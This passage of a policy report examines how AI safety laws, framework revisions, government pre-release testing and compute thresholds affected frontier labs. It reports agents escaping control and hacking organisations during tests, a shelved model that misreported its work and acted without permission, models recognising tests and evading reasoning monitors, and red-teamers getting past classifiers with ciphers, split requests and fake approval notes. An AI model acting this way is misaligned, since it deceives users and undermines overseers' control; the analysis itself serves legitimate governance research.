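Labs had safety frameworks before these laws, so the laws' main effect might be to stop labs from weakening their promises. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu counts as a commitment any statement by a company that promises a practice, in wording from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters who must act, what the commitment covers, when it applies, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result.

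The revisions below all involve a test, a threshold or a rule on when to stop, except Microsoft's, which changed how often the company reviews its framework.

| Company and revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures aren't ready | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | No |
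| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Use outside evaluators at its own discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | The same threshold without the number | Partly; it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause training a model that needs stronger security until the security is in place | Delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors | Yes |
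| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Do so at least every twelve months | Partly |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Yes |
| xAI, 2026 | Deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Judge whether each risk is acceptable, with no number given | No |

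Microsoft explained the change to its review schedule as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least every twelve months, which apparently gave Microsoft a reason to review its framework less often than before. This is unusually direct evidence that a law influenced a revision, though the revision concerned the review schedule and not a training decision.

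xAI's new text uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", which suggests that the company rewrote the passage with the EU in mind. If so, a European rule may have helped to remove a numerical test from a framework. But xAI gave no explanation for the revision, and it may have dropped the number because a model that lies almost half the time is hardly reassuring. It is "possible" that the EU rules led xAI to drop this evaluation gate. The company may also still run the test without promising to.

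Anthropic's explanation for the 2026 revision of its safety framework points to competition. It wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. A law that applied to every lab could in principle solve this problem, but neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a lab to pause training when a model reaches a particular level of capability.

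Labs also added and kept commitments. Meta added 57 in its 2026 revision, and Google DeepMind strengthened ten and weakened six in its latest revision. Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months and dropped a rule requiring a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. In its next revision, the company left 56 of 61 commitments materially unchanged.

### How many changes went unannounced?

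Zhu's main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account of a revision. It has two forms:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose the imaginary lab makes three changes to its medical safety policy. It blocks a release at a failure rate of 2% instead of 1%. It tests models once a year instead of every quarter. It also changes "will" to "may" in the sentence about outside pharmacists reviewing the results. The changelog reads, "We raised the release threshold to 2% and updated our testing schedule."

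The lab announced the first change. It only partly announced the second, disclosing that the schedule changed but not that tests became less frequent. It did not announce the third. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% under the strict count, which includes the partly announced change, and 33% under the lenient count, which does not.

The actual results were similar. Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. These figures leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. They also leave out xAI's four revisions, for which the company published no account. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

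Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share of all earlier commitments affected in these ways is smaller, because companies left about 43% of them materially unchanged. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting those as changes would reduce the 75% to about 48%, although a new commitment may require little of the company.

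Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones under the strict measure (70% and 52%), but the gap almost disappears under the lenient measure (33% and 30%). The difference therefore comes mainly from changes that companies mentioned without saying whether they weakened or strengthened a commitment, such as Google DeepMind's claim to have "sharpened" its definitions when it removed a number. Zhu notes that this pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, but does not claim that companies meant to hide anything.

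The study's biggest weakness is that only one person worked on the coding. Zhu wrote the rules, and a Claude model did the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Every later reliability test also used Claude models, which are made by a company whose frameworks they were coding.

Two other Claude models disagreed fairly often with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change. Their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. When Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks more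 robust, but it also depends on how finely one divides the text, and it drops to 49% when changes are grouped by section of the document.

The laws don't appear to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after. It was 56% before August 2025, when signatories were supposed to start following the EU Code, and 68% after. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly after SB 53 took effect, from 78% to 72%. There are too few revisions to attribute any of these differences to a law.

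SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy both with a general explanation. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. The AI Office could start checking this now, because signatories to the Code must send it each framework update within five business days.

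A careful reader of one framework may miss a promise that the company has moved to another document. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance framework, but its account of the revision didn't connect the two. The compliance framework has a changelog for four versions, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. A company that keeps its original policy separate from its legal framework may also be able to put its firmest promises in the one that regulators are less likely to enforce.

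### Enforcement so far

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office could only hold technical discussions with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes these discussions as a "first tool of choice".

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about how they assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how labs stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. If a company ignores a formal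 request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to these incidents, because it exempts models used for research and development before they reach the market. If they are right, the Act's safety duties could fail to cover much of the period in which a lab trains a model and decides whether to continue.

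Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The answers could be excellent evidence for tracing policy's influence, but the Commission may never publish them, and the incidents themselves gave both labs a strong reason to change regardless of policy. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's early choices will determine whether developers treat the Code as serious compliance or "a voluntary gesture".

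In the first prominent complaint under California's SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards applied only when that risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If OpenAI's reading is correct, its framework did not require it to add the safeguards to this model.

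The state has since pursued OpenAI because agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

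The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards from models during training and experiments, and kept testing despite signs that agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegations concern how a lab runs its tests, and a court could order changes. Discovery may reveal why OpenAI ran the tests as it did. The complaint says the company has so far answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

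### What whistleblowers can add

Employees may know things that neither a framework nor a model report reveals. Someone on the testing team may know that a model failed a test, that a manager raised the pass mark afterwards, or that the lab trained the model further until it passed. A lawyer may know whether anyone mentioned SB 53 when the lab decided how to respond. A researcher would ideally have both accounts, since the first can show a change in training and the second can link it to the law.

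Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's special protection of risk staff. The law also requires large developers to let risk staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and those concerns might leave a dated record that a court could later obtain.

Illinois's SB 315 may lead to more public evidence. From 2027, it will bar companies from retaliating against employees who disclose a breach in good faith. The provision does not limit whom they can tell, so it may protect an employee who speaks to a journalist. In the EU, the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, and staff with contracts under EU law have separate protection against retaliation. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

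### A minimum standard or a reward for vagueness?

Supporters of these laws can argue that labs would otherwise abandon their safety practices under competitive pressure. The concern is well founded, because some labs weakened important promises before the laws took effect. A large developer in California can no longer withdraw its framework or ignore it without risking a fine. Publication also lets rivals, journalists and groups like the Midas Project compare a developer's conduct with its promises.

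OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 is the best example of how a safety framework may have affected training, because the company cited its own cyber threshold. By then, OpenAI could have broken the law by ignoring its framework. But it had used such thresholds since 2023, and the Hugging Face attack was reason enough to pause, so the claim that SB 53 or the EU Code contributed is only "possible".

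Critics can point out that the state laws penalize labs for breaking their published commitments, so a lab can protect itself by committing to less. A lab that sets a precise threshold risks a $1 million penalty for each violation. Retraining a model to meet the threshold could cost millions, while rewriting the threshold costs almost nothing. A lab that expects to miss its threshold therefore has a financial reason to change it, which it can do if it publishes the new version and a justification.

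Several labs replaced firm rules with looser ones. The laws did not prevent this, but they were probably not the main cause. Google DeepMind dropped its number before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic blamed conditions across the industry. The laws require a lab to have a framework and report on its tests, but the state laws let the lab decide what counts as passing. The EU's limit on vagueness is stronger on paper because the AI Office can reject a company's argument that a risk is acceptable, though it has not yet done so publicly.

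It is "possible" that at least one of these laws made a lab keep an evaluation gate it would otherwise have dropped. Illinois's audits may eventually provide better evidence. From 2028, auditors will have to explain any material failure to follow the law's framework requirements, and developers will have to publish a redacted copy of each report. If a report described a lab training a model further because its framework required it, that would show that the commitment affected training. But if the lab had promised only to "carefully consider" the test results, it could pass its audit without retraining anything.

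## Government testing before release

The state laws let a lab test its own model against its own framework, while a government tester can run tests that the lab didn't write. Two institutes do most of this government testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Both depend on labs for access, and neither can forbid a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, but labs don't need its approval before releasing one.

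### How the tests work

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and inherited the institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, signed on 5 May 2026, allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

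By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and labs also supplied versions with weaker safeguards (The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). A tester might want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The public version refuses to answer, so the tester can't find out how much help it could give someone who got round the refusal or stole the weights. With a version that answers freely, the tester can measure the danger first and then test the safeguards separately.

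The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). It now tests for more than dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment (how well it does what people want) and of how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning.

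| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreements with labs | Agreements with labs | EU AI Act |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | The same, plus safeguards and alignment | Compliance and systemic risk |
| Who sees the results | The lab and the government; the public sees some | The lab and the government; the public sees some | The Commission and the developer |
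| Power over a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

Testers usually receive a model when pre-training is over and post-training is nearly finished. A bad result is therefore likely to lead to a filter or more post-training, though it might influence the data for the next model.

Outsiders see only part of the results. The UK institute published its cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When an institute doesn't publish its findings, the lab decides how much of them to include in its system card. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and those results may never be made public.

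The European Commission can evaluate a model if a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the AI Act, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. But the Act has no licensing step, so a developer that has sent its safety report to the AI Office can release the model without waiting for a reply.

### Did testing become compulsory in 2026?

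The US agreements of 2026 did not make government testing before release compulsory, because they rest on the companies' consent. The government came closest to requiring it in June, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

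This was a request, though it resembled a licence. OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, because four months earlier the administration had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The request concerned who could use the model and came too late to affect GPT-5.6's pre-training, so the claim that it did is rated "no path". The preview could have led to more post-training if early customers found faults, so that claim is rated "possible".

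### What labs changed after outside tests

The best evidence that these tests change anything comes from July 2025, when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws and combined them with text that hijacked the agent, which let them control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), says the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix was almost certainly too quick to have involved any training.

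The UK AI Security Institute tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that screen prompts and answers.

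Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Testers from both institutes got past Claude's classifiers by writing requests in cipher, splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, and adding false notes that a human had already approved the exchange. One method worked on so many requests that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

The claim that government tests led labs to retrain their safeguards is "supported". The repairs match what the testers found, and a lab is unlikely to have fixed a flaw it didn't know about. But most of the evidence is the companies' own descriptions, which they wrote partly to show governments that the partnership works. The claim that these tests also led labs to retrain their main models is only "possible".

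Safeguards have become harder to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's. The labs also had their own reasons to improve. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

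### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a failed test stopping a release came from a lab's own researchers. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

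Several outlets carried the story, but not all of them are independent sources. The Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relies on the *Journal*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is therefore well established, but the reasons for it come from the company.

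Jain compared the new model with the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, and the tests were OpenAI's. These tests don't fit neatly into the company's Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds concern a model's capabilities. OpenAI says a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Lying about finished work is a fault in how a model behaves, however capable it is. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The standard the model was held to therefore seems to have been an internal one for alignment, which the company could set and change by itself.

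OpenAI described its approach more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The document divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use and release. Alignment testing takes place at the internal-use stage, and the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, halts the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The document came out seven weeks after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can explain that decision only if OpenAI was already using the rules it describes.

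California law could have played some part. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control (OpenAI (2026)). An agent that deceives users and exceeds its instructions could arguably count as either, which would have made releasing it a legal risk in the state. California had also served its subpoena on OpenAI that month, and the European Commission had asked about the company's safety practices in August.

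The decision can be explained without any law or government test. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies about its work, and after the attack on Hugging Face, another runaway model would have been a disaster for the company. A $1 million fine is trivial next to the revenue from a new flagship model. Altman had also joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so the company had a reason to be seen slowing down even if no law was expected. The claim that an existing or expected law contributed is graded "possible". The claim that a government institute's test contributed gets the same grade, because there is little evidence for it beyond OpenAI's agreements with both institutes.

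After the failed test, OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later models safer. It published a system card for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)) and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, it was more likely to leave out obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Although OpenAI had just scrapped a model over honesty, it reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which takes fewer resources than further training.

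OpenAI may also be moving its safety checks to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called this requirement an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to implement it. A safety case, also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. If OpenAI follows through, a weak safety case could stop a training run before there is a finished model for CAISI to test.

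### When a model recognises a test

Pre-release testing relies on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish the two more often, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) that, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. This figure excludes any suspicions the model did not state. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good results depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

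According to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card, six days after publishing it, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

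Passing a safety test can be weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would recommend dangerous drug doses in ordinary use. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the tester's estimate from 10% to about 2%. But if the dangerous model recognises the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%.

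Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take this argument further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability, but not that it has no hidden objective, since a model that hides one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They propose letting evaluators examine the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators rarely get the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods aren't yet mature enough to solve the problem alone.

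Models' ability to recognize tests also makes it harder to trace a policy's effect on training. If a new rule takes effect and the next model does better in tests, the lab may have trained it to behave better, or the model may just have become better at recognizing tests. A researcher comparing the two models should check whether the newer one recognizes tests more often.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

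Outside evaluators can learn things from a lab's staff that no test would reveal, such as which results looked odd to the people who built the model. A dispute at OpenAI put that contact in question. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

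The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

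Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A lab can legitimately keep some secrets even from an evaluator with access. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. California's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't help in such a case, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides better than either side's memory of a conversation.

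### What approval before release would change

Three major proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, a power that CAISI lacks. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Transformer compares the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. China already requires an assessment before public release, but it mainly covers content. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

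Dario Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) overlaps with these bills. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Requiring approval before release would change the cost condition for a lab more than any fine now in force. Suppose a new model would add $10 million a day to a lab's revenue. A $20 million round of post-training would pay for itself if it brought approval forward by more than two days. If the test were voluntary, the same lab could read the results, add a filter and release on schedule. Required approval would affect training only if the government refused to accept a filter instead, and a regulator might well accept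 one.

A power to block training would let the government influence decisions that testing at release cannot. Evaluators inside a lab could see a run in progress, compare checkpoints and ask why the team changed its data. They would also create the dated records that researchers now lack for tracing the effects of policy, though researchers could use these records only if the law gave them access.

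One serious objection is that large labs could survive assessments and waiting periods that would put a smaller competitor out of business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Another objection is that a government could abuse its approval power for political ends. A federal judge found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and such an administration could be slow to approve the models of a company it disliked. OpenAI wants to start with voluntary industry standards, "with or without government support", while it seeks compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

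Supporters can answer that labs will allow voluntary access only while it is convenient, and that a lab under pressure from a rival has a strong incentive to shorten a test. That seems right, but once a release depends on one set of compulsory tests, a lab will train its models to pass them, and a model that has learned to recognize an official test is the hardest to judge.

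## Training compute thresholds

Government testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished, but a lab knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, because it has to set the chips aside. Several governments therefore use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares a quantity, such as a model's training compute, with a fixed value, and developers above that value face more scrutiny than those below it.

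A threshold might lead a developer to plan a smaller run, or it might leave the run unchanged but impose duties that affect the model later, such as a test before release. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### What each threshold triggers

| Threshold | Source | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | A model that generates text, speech, images or video probably counts as general-purpose, so its developer must publish a training data summary, among other duties |
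| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings the safety duties |
| One third of the original model's compute | European Commission guidelines | A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modification |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | The developer must report on each new model, and must also publish a safety framework if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
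| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order of October 2023 | Developers had to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is low enough that many start-ups can afford to reach it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of training at that scale at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But compute alone doesn't make a model general-purpose. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech would fall outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP.

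*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. Staying below the threshold therefore does not guarantee that a developer avoids the duties attached to systemic-risk models.

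Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies an existing model becomes a developer in its own right once it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less than that.

The EU threshold did not change in 2026, although several governments wanted it to. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The Commission alone can change it through a delegated act, but in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported that it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The amending act of July 2026 did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In September, *Beyond Training*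 (2026), a survey of these rules, still gave the threshold as 10^25.

### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, or weight, to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

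Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

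The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward the total, as well as pre-training. Suppose the developer stops at 15 trillion tokens, but produced one trillion of them using a larger model with 600 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and takes the total over the threshold, to 1.02 × 10^25.

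The other common method, based on hardware, multiplies chip-hours by each chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the lab achieved in practice. *Compute-intensive models*, an early 2025 table by the research institute Epoch AI, applies both methods to Llama 3.1-70B. The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware method gives 9.98 × 10^24, assuming that Meta got 40% of its chips' top speed. At 41%, the result would have been over the EU threshold. Epoch AI settled on 7.9 × 10^24.

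Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare the two methods to check what a developer declares. This might expose a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but it would not catch one that underreported by 5%, because honest estimates for the same model can differ by more than half. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators in the jurisdictions it covers rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

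### What a developer would gain by staying below

A developer that crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Staying below the threshold avoids these duties but gives up whatever the extra compute would have added to the model.

The developer with 17 trillion tokens could bring its training compute down to 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP by dropping 400 billion of them, about 2% of the data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the cut equals less than a week of growth, and most users would never notice it. It could be worth making if the duties cost even a few hundred thousand euros a year.

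The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To get below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, xAI would have had to shrink the run fiftyfold, to the scale of the largest runs about two and a half years earlier. Better algorithms would have made up for some of the lost capability, but rivals would have had them too. No frontier lab would give up that much to avoid writing safety reports, especially when most of them already publish safety frameworks.

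The threshold is therefore most likely to affect the size of a training run at mid-sized developers whose models would otherwise fall slightly above it. The Commission also has less reason to designate those models if they are well short of the frontier.

### The bunching test

Economists typically look for this kind of avoidance by checking for "bunching". If some companies shrink to escape a rule that applies above a certain size, there should be unusually many cases just below the threshold and unusually few just above it.

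The best-known example comes from France, where companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council with wider powers. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more French firms with 49 employees than with 50, a drop that no ordinary business reason would explain. Later work by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu suggested that at least part of the gap came from firms under-reporting their staff rather than limiting their size.

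To apply the test to AI models, a researcher needs to calculate

excess = models counted just below the line − models expected there without the rule

The expected number of models near the threshold is hard to estimate. The usual approach is to fit a smooth curve to the counts further away and use it to predict the count close to the threshold. With so few models, about the best one can do is compare the counts in equal ranges on either side.

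*Compute-intensive models* includes 18 models within a factor of 1.6 of 10^25 FLOP, 12 below it and six above. This is weak evidence of bunching below the threshold, because three of the 12 are reworked versions of other models in the same range. Without them, the split is nine to six. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, nine or more of the 15 would fall below the threshold about 30% of the time.

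Regulation is also a poor explanation for these particular models. The table ends in February 2025, before the EU duties applied, and Google's PaLM 2 came out before EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold. Developers of the later models could have been planning ahead, but seven of the original 12 models have between 70 and 73 billion parameters, a popular size, and training a model of that size on 15 to 18 trillion tokens takes a little under 10^25 operations. Meta released its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same day as the 405-billion version, which used nearly four times the EU threshold, so it was evidently not trying to stay below the threshold.

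The same count for models trained since August 2025 would run into two problems. The first is that there are few models. If a researcher expected nine models just below the threshold, chance alone would produce 15 or more about 4% of the time, even if developers acted independently. At least six models would have to be there because of the rule before the excess could be distinguished from chance, and there may not be six developers in the world with a reason to keep a model below the threshold.

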